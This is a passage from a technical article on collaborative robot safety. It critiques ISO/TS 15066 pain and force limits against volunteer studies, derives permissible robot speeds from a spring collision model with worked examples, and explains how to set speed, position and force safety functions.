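| Body point | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Impact pressure (N/cm²) | Impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 120 / 50 | 140 / 80 | 240 / 80 | 280 / 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 / 50 | 110 / 60 | 280 / 60 | 220 / 90 |
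| Deltoid (outer shoulder muscle) | 190 / 70 | 150 / 100 | 380 / 100 | 300 / 110 |
| Palm | 260 / 60 | 140 / 150 | 520 / 280 | 280 / 330 |
| Back of the hand | 190–200 / 170 | 140 / 150 | 380–400 / 470 | 280 / 250 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 / 70 | 220 / 140 | 500 / 160 | 440 / 200 |

The two sets of limits are nearly the same for forces on the hand. This is reassuring for bench work, where the hand is the body part most likely to be in the robot's path. On the trunk and thigh, the specification allows more than twice the impact force that Behrens and colleagues propose as a limit. This difference matters more with a planner, because it may not keep the gripper at bench height.

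### Where doubling the limit is too generous

Behrens and colleagues found that impacts started to hurt at 1.1 to 5.6 times the load at which clamping did, whereas the factor of two implies that they always start to hurt at twice that load. The ratio averaged 2.8 for semi-sharp contact (range 1.4 to 5.6) and 1.8 for blunt contact (range 1.1 to 2.7).

For blunt impacts, doubling the clamping limit allows too much force on most of the body, including the head, trunk, forearm, thigh, knee and shin, where the proposed impact limit is less than twice the clamping limit. The ratio is lowest at the deltoid, with proposed limits of 100 newtons for a clamp and 110 for an impact. Doubling is adequate for the fingers, the palm and the base of the thumb, where people tolerate a short blow much better than a squeeze. For semi-sharp impacts, doubling sets the limit too high on the head and face, the shoulder,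 the chest and the abdomen, and lower than necessary on most of the arm and on the hand and lower leg.

The ratios for semi-sharp contact are less certain than those for blunt contact. Only 11 people took the semi-sharp clamping test, while about 40 took the impact test at most points on the body. For the lower back, the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the clamping limit runs from 31 to 151 newtons per square centimetre. Separate groups also took the clamping and impact tests, so the ratios are based on results from different people.

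A wrong factor causes the largest error when the value it multiplies is also wrong. For the abdomen, ISO/TS 15066 starts from 140 newtons per square centimetre and doubles it to 280, while Behrens and colleagues propose 60. Most of the difference comes from the starting value of 140, which was measured in Mainz.

### Doubts about the Mainz pressures

Behrens and colleagues tested the 11 people in the semi-sharp clamping test as a control group, using the Mainz plunger and procedure to see whether the results would match those from Mainz. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average about 2.8 times as high as the control group's, and almost seven times as high at the abdomen. According to Behrens and Pliske, the forces at which people reported pain differed far less. The two groups therefore seem to have felt pain under similar loads, and the results differ mainly in how much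 pressure those loads produced.

The results for the abdomen show what may have gone wrong. Mainz reported a pressure threshold of 335 newtons per square centimetre and a force threshold of 36 newtons. The plunger's face had an area of 1.96 square centimetres, so 36 newtons would produce an average pressure of about 18 newtons per square centimetre. To reach 335, the pressure somewhere on the plunger would have had to be about 18 times the average. That could happen against bone, but soft tissue wraps around a plunger and evens out the load.

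One possible source of error is the pressure-sensing film, which did not cover the plunger's rounded corners, so both laboratories had to estimate the missing values. Fraunhofer then rescaled its pressures so that they added up to the measured force, but it could not confirm its estimates because the necessary computer simulation exceeded the budget.

Park and colleagues obtained results much closer to Fraunhofer's than to Mainz's. Without them, a control group of 11 would be weak grounds for rejecting a study of 100 people. Park's team pressed a plunger of the same size against 15 points on the bodies of 90 men aged 20 to 50. The volunteers stopped the machine at 4 to 5 on a ten-point pain scale, a higher level than the other laboratories used. The researchers described this as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Most of the thresholds were still lower than in Mainz, although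 the higher pain level should have raised them.

At the thigh, the highest pain threshold among the 90 men was 182 newtons per square centimetre, but ISO/TS 15066 allows 250. The limits for the palm and for the nerve at the elbow are also higher than any threshold that Park and colleagues recorded there. By these measurements, all the men would have been in pain at these three places before the robot reached the limit. At the back of the hand, however, the limit is below the 75th percentile of the Korean group's thresholds.

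Behrens and Pliske wrote that they did not believe the Mainz values represent people's actual pain thresholds, and strongly recommended their own values for future standards. The evidence favours their values, although someone should repeat the semi-sharp clamping test with a larger group that includes women. DGUV has passed the Fraunhofer results to the standards committees. Until an integrator knows which values a pressure limit is based on, it would be prudent to treat the limits for fleshy parts of the body as too high, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

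### Impacts on people who can move

The Fraunhofer pendulum struck body parts that straps held in place, whereas a worker's arm usually gives way. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a Korean trial with a co-author from Fraunhofer, did not restrain the body. The researchers swung a pendulum of about 13 kilograms at the deltoid and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They used an aluminium wedge with an edge radius of 5 millimetres and an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres. The speed started at 0.8 metres per second and could rise to 2.

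The force peaked on average 28 to 41 milliseconds after first contact, too soon for anyone to pull away. Pain began at higher forces than in the Fraunhofer experiments but below the limits in ISO/TS 15066. The researchers attributed the difference from Fraunhofer to the body parts being free to move and the contact surfaces being larger. In the Korean trial the deltoid tolerated more force than the thigh, the reverse of what Fraunhofer had found. This may be because a seated person's arm can swing away from a blow more easily than a standing person's thigh.

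At a workbench, the Korean values suit a worker's arm that hangs free, and the Fraunhofer values are safer for an arm that rests against something. An integrator can tell which situation applies when the robot runs a fixed program, but should use the lower values if a planner chooses the path.

### The distance from pain to injury

Limits based on pain protect people from injury only if pain begins at a load some margin below the load that injures. Behrens and colleagues write that blunt injuries begin at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. They call these "initial findings" and say that only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people.

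Behrens and Elkmann describe the Fraunhofer injury experiment, which had groups of 14, 4 and 3 volunteers and covered four points on the upper arm, forearm and back of the hand. The researchers raised the pendulum's speed step by step until a bruise or swelling appeared, waiting more than seven days between blows. In one recorded test, a 16.5-kilogram mass hit a volunteer at 1 metre per second with a peak force of 928 newtons, and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. That force is about three times the specification's impact limit for any part of the arm or hand.

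In the experiment, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) revealed injuries that examination by eye had missed, so a threshold based on visible bruises is too high. The talk's list of findings also includes the claim that the pain thresholds exceed the injury thresholds. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the factor of three, but the inconsistency is a reason to be cautious about relying on that factor.

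Fraunhofer's later paper, *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* (2023), examines whether pain limits also protect people from injury. Its 22 volunteers received blows to the hand and arm over several weeks. The researchers compared existing pain limits with the load that injures a quarter of people, and concluded that the pain limits give suitable protection, though not at every point.

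Even if the typical injury threshold is three times the typical pain threshold, the margin is smaller for people who are easily injured. Suppose both thresholds vary between people as much as the pain threshold does on the back of the hand. The limit, set at the 75th percentile of pain, is then 1.36 times the typical pain threshold. The most easily injured quarter of people are injured at or below 3 ÷ 1.36, or 2.2, times the typical pain threshold. The load that injures one person in four is therefore only about 1.6 times the limit.

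The force limits may leave even less margin. Behrens and colleagues put the 75th percentile of pain from a blunt impact to the deltoid at 110 newtons. Three times that is 330 newtons, and ISO/TS 15066 allows 300. The margin is wider if the arm can swing away, as the Korean trial suggests, but it is small for someone leaning against a machine.

Other studies found only minor injuries or none. Behrens and colleagues saw no injuries in their pain tests. Park and colleagues had a dermatologist examine 4,050 skin photographs taken straight after each measurement. They mostly showed dents and redness, along with four scratches, and none of the marks lasted until the next day. In another Korean study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), volunteers continued until they could bear no more. Pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, the bearable maximum was above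 them, and only very few people had minor bruises afterwards. For healthy volunteers, the limits thus seem to lie between the onset of pain and the most pain they can bear.

### Whether pain or injury should set the limit

Researchers disagree about whether a standard should base its limits on the onset of pain or the onset of injury. Behrens and colleagues expect limits based on pain to make robots slow, and ask whether the loss of productivity is justified when injury begins at much higher loads. They want wider discussion of including the onset of injury in future standards. They also point out that a person's mood and nervous system affect when pain begins, which makes the onset of pain a less objective measure than a bruise.

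Park and colleagues defend pain as the criterion. Nobody has accurate data on when mild injuries begin, and there are ethical limits to experiments that injure people. A volunteer can stop a pain test before any harm occurs. Under DGUV's approach, the risk assessment determines whether pain or slight injury is the right threshold for a given collision.

The case for higher limits is strongest for a robot that repeats one program, because the integrator can measure every likely contact and might reasonably give up some of the margin between pain and injury in return for speed. A planner can cause contacts that nobody measured, at points where the limits may be wrong and with people more fragile than the volunteers. The margin allows for those errors. Raising the limit to the onset of injury would remove it in the application that needs it most, on the evidence of tests on the arms and hands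 of about 20 people.

### People, body parts and contacts that the studies left out

The Mainz and Fraunhofer experiments, the study by Park and colleagues, and the 2024 trial included no children and no one over 67. Fraunhofer accepted people of working age, 16 to 67 in Germany, and doctors excluded candidates whose existing conditions could cause complications or distort the results. Park's study and the 2024 trial included only men, most of them young. Age may matter even among adults, as men under 30 in Park's study had thresholds 3 to 33% lower than older men. Fraunhofer found no significant difference in tolerance between industrial workers and other people.

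The doctors who advised Fraunhofer ruled out any test on the neck muscle. Nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow could make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. Behrens and colleagues therefore estimated the limits for the neck by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2, which gave 110 newtons for a blunt impact. DGUV's annex applies the usual factor of two to the neck, giving 300 newtons. An integrator should not rely on a limit that high for a blow that doctors considered too dangerous to test. DGUV advises keeping the head and neck out of the robot's working area, and a safety function can enforce this whatever the planner commands.

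Sensitivity to pain varies considerably even within small areas of skin, and Behrens and colleagues conclude that the other limits hold for the points where the plunger landed but not for the regions around them. A robot whose planner chooses a new direction of approach each time will rarely hit one of the 29 points exactly.

Shape matters in the same way. Fraunhofer classed contact areas of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp and tested nothing that small. The algometer measured only force straight into the skin, so it could not show what happens when an edge drags across the skin as it presses.

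These studies also did not measure how many impacts just below the limit a forearm can take in an hour before it bruises. In the pain tests, the pendulum hit the same spot about every five seconds, and the researchers cite earlier work that found no clear effect of such repetition on the pain threshold. In the injury experiment, more than a week passed between blows. A planner that keeps retrying a failed grasp, or an attacker who restarts the arm after every stop, could deliver dozens of such impacts in an hour.

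## Calculating a safe speed from a force or pressure limit

The biomechanical limits are forces and pressures, but an integrator mostly has to set a speed, because the initial impact occurs before the arm can react. ISO/TS 15066 contains a collision model that converts a force or pressure limit into a speed limit. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO moved the method unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025.

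### Two masses and a spring

The model replaces the robot with a block of mass mR and the body part with a block of mass mH. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the skin and flesh that the contact compresses. The robot block moves in a straight line at speed v and hits the body block, which is at rest. No other force acts on either block, so the model leaves out the robot's motors.

The spring slows the robot and accelerates the body part until both move at the same speed, w. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force on the tissue is at its peak. The total momentum is the same as before the impact:

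mR v = (mR + mH) w

Some of the kinetic energy has gone, however. Subtracting the energy at that moment from the energy before the impact, and replacing w with its value from the first equation, gives:

½ mR v² − ½ (mR + mH) w² = ½ m v², where m = mR mH ÷ (mR + mH)

Physicists call m the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy is in the spring, which stores F² ÷ 2k when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two energies equal and using the biomechanical limit for F gives the highest permissible speed:

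v = F ÷ √(k m)

If a pressure limit p applies, the integrator multiplies it by the contact area A and uses F = pA.

Researchers disagree about whether this model is too cautious. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, object that it assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart, whereas most real impacts include some rebound. Zanella and colleagues reply that rebound makes no difference, because it begins only after the spring has reached its shortest length and the tissue has taken the peak load. Their derivation supports this, since it requires no assumption about what happens after the peak. The model's doubtful assumptions are the values of the masses and the stiffness, and the absence of motors.

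### A worked example

Suppose the moving parts of an arm have a mass of 20 kilograms, and its gripper and workpiece add 5 kilograms. Under ISO's simple rule, the robot's effective mass, mR, is half the moving mass plus all of the load, so mR = 20 ÷ 2 + 5 = 15 kilograms.

For an impact on the chest, the force limit is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre) and the body's effective mass is 40 kilograms. The reduced mass is 15 × 40 ÷ 55, or 10.9 kilograms. The permissible speed is therefore 280 ÷ √(25,000 × 10.9), or about 0.54 metres per second.

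A hand has the same force limit and is three times as stiff, which alone would lower the permissible speed. But its effective mass is only 0.6 kilograms, so the arm pushes it away before the tissue compresses much. The reduced mass is 0.58 kilograms, and the permissible speed rises to about 1.35 metres per second.

A hand lying on a bench cannot move aside. The bench effectively gives it infinite mass, so the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 15 kilograms. The safe speed falls to 0.26 metres per second at the impact limit of 280 newtons, and to 0.13 at the clamping limit of 140. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same two calculated speeds for a UR10e, a common arm from Universal Robots, also treated as 15 kilograms.

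The next table repeats the calculation for other body parts. The stiffnesses and masses are the ISO/TS 15066 values that *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* lists. The last column assumes that the body part cannot move and uses the lower limit for clamping.

| Body region | Impact limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed if free (m/s) | Speed if clamped (m/s) |
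|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Neck | 300 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Abdomen | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| Hand and fingers | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
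| Thigh and knee | 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Lower leg | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The effective mass of a body part can be greater than its actual mass because a collision also moves other parts of the body. Zanella and colleagues give the example of the thigh, which weighs about 9.8 kilograms in an average man but has an effective mass of 75 kilograms, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away and the blow has to move the whole body. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, since part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

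Bracing can raise these masses. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* gives 5.6 kilograms for an entire arm. If a worker holds the arm stiffly in line with the impact, so that its whole mass acts behind the hand, the permissible speed for the hand falls from 1.35 to about 0.51 metres per second, even when there is no bench behind the hand.

The formula can be badly misleading. For the neck, it allows 1.27 metres per second because the effective mass is small and the force limit is high, but no impact test supports that limit. Using Behrens and colleagues' estimate of 110 newtons instead would reduce the speed to 0.47 metres per second.

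Permissible speed is proportional to the force limit, so a percentage error in the limit produces the same percentage error in the speed. With the 110 newtons that Behrens and colleagues propose for an impact on the breastbone, the permissible speed for the chest drops from 0.54 to 0.21 metres per second. Errors in mass and stiffness matter less because both are under a square root in the formula. If the arm picks up another 5 kilograms, mR rises by a third, but the permissible speed for a clamped hand falls only from 0.13 to 0.11 metres per second.

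ISO's energy limit for the face allows about twice the speed that its force limit does. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* takes an energy limit of 0.11 joules for the face from the final draft of the 2025 standard. By the spring formula, that corresponds to about 130 newtons, but the force limit for the face is 65 newtons. The energy limit for the chest, 1.6 joules, does match the chest's force limit. Integrators who start from the energy limits should therefore calculate the speed for the face from 65 newtons instead.

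The formula uses the robot's speed relative to the body. If a worker reaches towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the arm may move towards the worker at only 0.35 metres per second before the impact reaches the limit for a free hand. A safety function can limit only the robot's speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that most PFL methods, including its own, assume people do not move into a painful contact.

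### Small contact areas

All the speeds in the table assume a contact area large enough for force to be the stricter limit. For the back of the hand, the impact limits are 280 newtons for force and 380 newtons per square centimetre for pressure, so pressure becomes the stricter limit when the contact area is below 280 ÷ 380, or about 0.74 square centimetres.

Suppose the gripper has a corner with a contact area of 0.25 square centimetres. The permissible force on the back of the hand is 380 × 0.25, or 95 newtons, and the speed for a free hand falls from 1.35 to 0.46 metres per second. If the gripper clamps the hand against the bench, the permissible force is 47.5 newtons and the speed is 0.045 metres per second. Even these limits are optimistic, because F = pA assumes that the pressure is uniform across the contact area.

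According to Zanella and colleagues, the permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the speed. They treat the published force limits as values for a nominal area of at most 1 square centimetre, which an integrator may raise for a larger area. DGUV's information sheet instead requires the integrator to check the force as well as the pressure, especially for broad or padded surfaces, because a soft blow can still overload deeper tissue. DGUV's reading is sounder because the force limits came from a separate review of injuries. Padding therefore allows a higher speed only until the contact force reaches its limit.

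### Why clamping decides the speed

Clamping lowers the permissible speed in two ways. It halves the force limit, except at the head, and it prevents the body part from moving away. The second effect is small for the chest, whose mass of 40 kilograms already exceeds the robot's 15, but large for the hand. When a hand is clamped, the halved limit cuts the permissible speed by a factor of two, and the lack of recoil cuts it by a further factor of five. DGUV writes that clamping of the hands and lower arms determines the design in most cases, and that the pressure at the edges of tools and workpieces is usually the deciding factor.

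ISO's method includes only the first of these effects. As Zanella and colleagues explain, it lowers the force limit for quasi-static contact but doesn't change the body's effective mass. In the worked example, an integrator who uses 140 newtons and a hand of 0.6 kilograms calculates a speed limit of 0.67 metres per second. If the hand is flat on the bench and cannot move, the same model predicts a force of about 710 newtons at that speed, five times the limit. Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend treating the body part as infinitely heavy whenever the robot could clamp it.

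An integrator who also treats a short clamp as a transient contact makes a larger mistake. Kirschner and colleagues applied that reading to four commercial arms and calculated speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second for a clamped hand. They did not test these speeds because they expected the force to exceed the 500 newtons that their measuring device could take.

With the correct mass, the integrator still has to choose between 0.26 and 0.13 metres per second. DGUV compares the first peak of a clamping contact with the impact limit and the lasting force with the clamping limit, which would allow 0.26 metres per second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) likewise uses the 280-newton limit for the first half second, giving 0.26 metres per second for the UR10e and 0.32 for a lighter arm from KUKA. A stricter reading applies the 140-newton limit from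 the first instant and gives 0.13 metres per second. This lower speed is the better starting point for a planner, because forces measured in clamping tests can considerably exceed the model's prediction.

Neither of these speeds limits the clamping force after the impact. That force depends on how hard the motors push, so an arm moving at one centimetre per second can still crush a hand if nothing stops it. Protecting against clamping therefore requires a force limit as well as a speed limit.

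### The robot's effective mass

ISO's rule takes the robot's mass to be the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, which gives the same number for every posture and direction. The mass that a person feels varies with both. If the arm were a uniform 20-kilogram rod that swings about one end, someone who pushed the free end sideways would feel only 6.7 kilograms, because the parts near the pivot hardly move. Someone who pushed it lengthwise, towards the pivot, could not move it, so its effective mass would be infinite. The half-mass rule gives 10 kilograms in both cases.

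For a real arm, engineers calculate the mass from the posture:

mR = 1 ÷ (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Read from right to left, the formula describes how the arm responds to a push of 1 newton in the direction u. Jᵀ converts the push into a torque at each joint. M⁻¹ converts the torques into joint accelerations, where M describes the arm's inertia in its current posture. J converts these into the acceleration of the contact point, and uᵀ picks out the component along the push. Mass is force divided by acceleration, and the force here is 1 newton, so the inverse of this component is the effective mass in the direction u.

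Zanella and colleagues cite experiments by Kirschner, Haddadin and others in Munich, which found that the half-mass rule was often too strict but in some postures so lax that it missed a hazard. To compare the speeds allowed by the half-mass rule and the posture formula, Zanella and colleagues calculated the mass both ways for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace and in 20 directions at each. The half-mass rule allowed 56 to 90% of the average speed that the posture formula allowed. The reduction in speed was smallest for a free hand, where the hand's own mass determines the result, and largest for the legs.

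An average of this kind helps an integrator whose program uses ordinary postures. When a planner chooses the postures, those where the rule is too lax matter more. Svarny and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a simplified three-link arm for downward impacts. It followed the same pattern as the forces they measured on real arms, which were highest near the base and at low heights above the bench. If a planner picks a housing near the base instead of one at arm's length, the arm may therefore hit harder at the same speed.

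Better formulas also require accurate data about the robot. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one of their four arms, the UR10e, and arrived at an effective mass of 10.9 kilograms for it. Svarny and colleagues used 15 kilograms for the same model, partly because theirs had a 1.8-kilogram protective cover. The difference changes the calculated safe speed for a clamped hand by about 17%.

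A more precise mass estimate can still give an unsafe speed. For the Franka arm, Kirschner and colleagues replaced the half-mass value of 5.5 kilograms with the posture-dependent 2.9 and raised the speed in their clamped-hand test from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second. The force then exceeded the limit at both positions they tested. They suspect that the force also depends on how soon the arm detects the contact and how far it travels while braking, which the model omits. The half-mass rule may have masked this omission by giving an overly cautious speed.

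Some researchers try to lower the effective mass through control. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* proposes a controller that responds to a push as if the arm were lighter, then uses the lower mass in the speed formula. In a simulation with the apparent mass halved, a three-joint arm finished a move in 2.84 seconds instead of 3.86. However, the arm's physical mass doesn't change, and the controller has to measure the contact force before it can yield, while the peak of an impact may come within 30 or 40 milliseconds. An integrator should not use the lower mass without tests showing that the controller reacts soon enough and a safety function that guarantees it does.

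### Choosing the contact to design for

If the program is fixed, the integrator can follow the arm through its cycle and list the possible contacts. DGUV suggests looking for cases such as a worker reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch, catching a falling part or clearing a fault. For the technician's bench, the list might include a hand under the gripper as it descends, a forearm beside its path and a chest at the edge of the bench. The integrator calculates a speed for each contact and can run the arm at 0.13 metres per second during the descent and faster elsewhere.

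A planner that only calls tested skills barely changes this list, provided that the integrator also considers what one skill may leave in the workspace for the next. An open-ended planner changes the list more because it may choose the posture, the path and the object in the gripper. It can even create new places where a hand could be clamped, for example by putting a heavy box in the middle of the bench.

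The speed must then be calculated for the worst contact the robot could make. For each of these choices, the integrator assumes the most harmful value unless a safety function or the physical layout rules it out. DGUV applies the same principle to measurements. It disregards any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function, and asks the integrator either to switch such limits off or to assume the greatest possible force, speed and range. The integrator therefore cannot rely on a planner to slow down near people, even if it nearly always does.

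The calculation becomes simpler once clamping is possible anywhere. The reduced mass is then just mR, and the formula separates into two factors:

v = (F ÷ √k) × (1 ÷ √mR)

F ÷ √k depends only on the body part and the other factor only on the robot, so the integrator can find the worst case for each separately. The face has the lowest value of F ÷ √k, followed by the forehead and then the hand. With an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the permissible speed is 0.06 metres per second if the arm can clamp a face. If the layout keeps heads out of reach, the permissible speed rises to 0.13 metres per second, which is low enough for blunt clamping of any other part of the body.

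Finding the largest effective mass is harder, because the posture formula gives an infinite value for a push straight along an outstretched arm, even though the arm cannot move in that direction and so cannot hit anything that way. Limiting the arm's kinetic energy avoids this problem because, in any posture, a collision can transfer no more than that energy plus whatever the motors add during the contact. If no part of the arm, gripper or workpiece moves faster than v, their combined kinetic energy is at most ½ × 25 × v² joules. Setting this equal to the 0.13 joules that a clamped hand can store at 140 newtons gives a speed limit of about 0.10 metres per second.

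This figure is stricter than the 0.13 from the half-mass rule, but it holds for every posture and direction. It is valid only if the safety function limits the speed of the elbow and the other links as well as the gripper, and the integrator adds the energy of the motors' rotors, which can turn much faster than the arm. Benzi and colleagues propose limiting the arm's kinetic energy directly, with a controller that gives the robot a fixed energy budget and needs no exact model of its masses, though they tested it only in simulation.

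### What the worst case costs

The table shows how long the example arm would take to move a gripper 60 centimetres across the bench and 10 centimetres down, ignoring the time to speed up and slow down. The first two rows use the half-mass rule, and the others use the full 25 kilograms because the planner may choose any posture.

| Contact that sets the speed | Speed (m/s) | Time for the move (s) |
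|---|---|---|
| Free chest | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Clamped hand | 0.13 | 5.3 |
| Clamped hand, any posture | 0.10 | 6.8 |
| Clamped face, any posture | 0.05 | 15 |
| Hand clamped by a 0.25 cm² corner, any posture | 0.03 | 20 |
| Free chest while crossing, clamped hand while descending, any posture | 0.45, then 0.10 | 2.3 |

Few businesses would accept a robot taking 20 seconds for a move that a person makes in one. The last row shows a way to recover most of the lost time. An arm can clamp a hand against a surface only when the gap between them is narrower than the hand's thickness, so the low speed has to apply only near surfaces. If a safety function enforces that speed within 10 centimetres of the bench, the arm can cross above that zone more than four times as fast. This works only if heads stay out of reach, nothing behind the worker could trap the chest, and the planner cannot create new surfaces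 inside the fast zone.

Zanella and colleagues found similar reductions in the allowed speed for the lighter Panda arm. Assuming a clamped hand and using the half-mass rule reduced the limit to 14% of the speed allowed for a free contact with the posture formula. If the integrator also had to assume that any contact might be with a face, the limit was 0.10 metres per second, or 5 to 12% of the speed otherwise allowed for parts of the body below the head.

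A speed of 0.25 metres per second, which many engineers consider safe for robots near people, is too high for the worst reachable contact in the example. At that speed, the model with the half-mass rule predicts a force of 265 newtons on a clamped hand, and an arm with an effective mass above about 17 kilograms would exceed even the impact limit of 280 newtons.

A robot that tracks people can keep much more of its speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* simulated a robot arm beside six people, using recordings of them stacking blocks, driving screws and doing other bench work. With sharp-edged tools, an arm always limited to 0.25 metres per second covered 38.5% of the path it would have covered without restrictions. An arm that slowed down only when it could reach someone, and then treated every contact as clamping, covered 82.3%. Distinguishing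 free from clamped contacts raised this to 92.5%.

The method suits planners because it checks each motion as it arrives, without needing the path in advance. But it relies on a motion-tracking system with a known maximum error and a fixed map of every surface that could trap someone. If the planner moves a heavy box, the map becomes outdated. If the system loses track of a person's hand, the arm may hit it at several times the safe speed.

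## Setting the safety functions that enforce the limits

The speeds calculated for the example bench protect people only once an integrator enters them in the safety controller, which runs the safety functions. For power and force limiting, DGUV normally expects a robot to monitor its speed, its position, and its force or torque. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. Setting these functions in roughly this order makes sense because speed determines the first impact, and the later settings depend on how fast the arm may be moving.

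### Speed

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the speed function in Part 1 continuously monitors the robot's components. Part 2 distinguishes a reduced speed of at most 0.25 metres per second from a monitored speed, whose value the integrator chooses. For a hand clamped against the example bench, the monitored speed was 0.13 metres per second, or 0.10 if the planner may choose any posture. The standard's reduced speed would be too fast in both cases, and *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* argues that it also suits only blunt surfaces.

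A monitoring function reacts only after the arm has passed the limit. If the arm is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared and the stop takes effect 20 milliseconds after the arm passes a limit of 0.13 metres per second, the arm will reach 0.17 metres per second, and the peak force on a clamped hand will be about 180 newtons instead of 138. A program written for the bench would never accelerate through the limit, but a planner might, and an attacker would do it on purpose. The integrator should therefore subtract the overshoot of 0.04 and set the monitored limit to 0.09 metres per second.

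A speed limit does not restrict where the arm goes, what it carries, or how hard it pushes once something blocks it.

### Position and space

Position monitoring keeps the arm inside boundaries that the integrator sets in the safety controller. DGUV uses it mainly to fit the work area to the parts of the body the robot could touch, for example by keeping the arm away from heads. Depending on the hazard, the integrator may have to monitor individual joints as well as the tool, since the robot's elbow can rise to face height while the gripper stays near the bench. DGUV is strictest about the eyes and larynx, which the robot must never touch.

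The boundary restrains only the robot, so a technician who bends down to look into a housing can bring their face into a space the arm is allowed to use. Where a risk to the head or neck remains, DGUV asks for extra guards, which can be transparent. It also suggests turning edges away from the operator during travel and, at a bench, directing large movements downwards. An integrator can write both measures into a fixed program, but a planner may do the opposite on its next motion unless a safety function limits the tool's orientation and the arm's direction of travel.

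The 2025 standard also provides for dynamic limits, which respond to changes in operating conditions. The example bench needs something like this, with a limit of 0.10 metres per second in the lowest 10 centimetres and 0.45 above. How well this works depends on how quickly the arm can slow down. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a UR10e brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.15 seconds. With those figures, if a planner sends the example arm straight down at 0.45 metres per second and the safety function responds only when the arm enters the slow zone, the arm needs almost 11 centimetres to stop. It would hit a hand 3 centimetres thick at about 0.44 metres per second. With a reaction time of 20 milliseconds, it would stop after 5 centimetres, before reaching the hand.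 The integrator has to raise the boundary by the distance the arm needs to slow down.

### Force and torque

Many robot arms estimate contact force from joint torque or motor current and stop when the estimate passes a threshold. Stopping limits how hard the arm can squeeze someone after an impact, but it doesn't limit the impact itself.

The spring model shows how little time there is. Take the example robot, with its effective mass of 15 kilograms, and a hand clamped on the bench, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The force t seconds after first contact is:

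F = v √(k m) × sin(t √(k ÷ m))

The force peaks after (π ÷ 2) × √(m ÷ k), or about 22 milliseconds. The peak is about 1,061 newtons for every metre per second of speed, so at 0.25 metres per second it is about 265 newtons.

Suppose the force threshold is 140 newtons. The contact force passes it after 8 milliseconds, which leaves 14 milliseconds before the peak for the controller to detect the contact, cut the drive and begin to brake. If that takes longer, the hand receives the full 265 newtons, even though the threshold is correct and the function is working as designed. Lowering the threshold to 50 newtons adds only about 5 milliseconds. Padding adds more. A pad half as stiff as the hand delays the peak to 38 milliseconds and reduces it to about 153 newtons.

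Like the speed formula, this calculation treats the arm as one rigid mass and the hand as a spring that absorbs no energy, and it leaves out the motors. Leaving out the motors is the most doubtful of these simplifications, because a motion controller drives them harder when the arm falls behind its commanded path. At the other extreme, the motors might hold the arm at full speed until the stop takes effect. The table compares this extreme with the calculation that leaves out the motors, assuming the stop takes effect 20 milliseconds after the force passes the threshold.

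| Speed (m/s) | Peak force, motors idle (N) | Peak force, motors hold speed, threshold 140 N (N) | Peak force, motors hold speed, threshold 50 N (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 106 | 309 | 226 |
| 0.13 | 138 | 362 | 281 |
| 0.25 | 265 | 579 | 501 |

A real arm lies between these extremes, depending on how strong its motors are and how stiffly its controller holds the path. The pushing may explain why Kirschner and colleagues measured higher forces on a clamped hand than the model predicted. Because of this pushing, an arm that is strong and slow to react can exceed the impact limit of 280 newtons even at 0.13 metres per second. The integrator then has to lower the speed or the threshold, or find an arm that stops sooner.

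Torque limits need similar care because the contact force they allow depends on the distance from the joint. If a shoulder joint may exert 50 newton-metres, the arm can press with 50 newtons at one metre from the joint, but with 250 newtons on a hand caught near the base, 20 centimetres from the joint.

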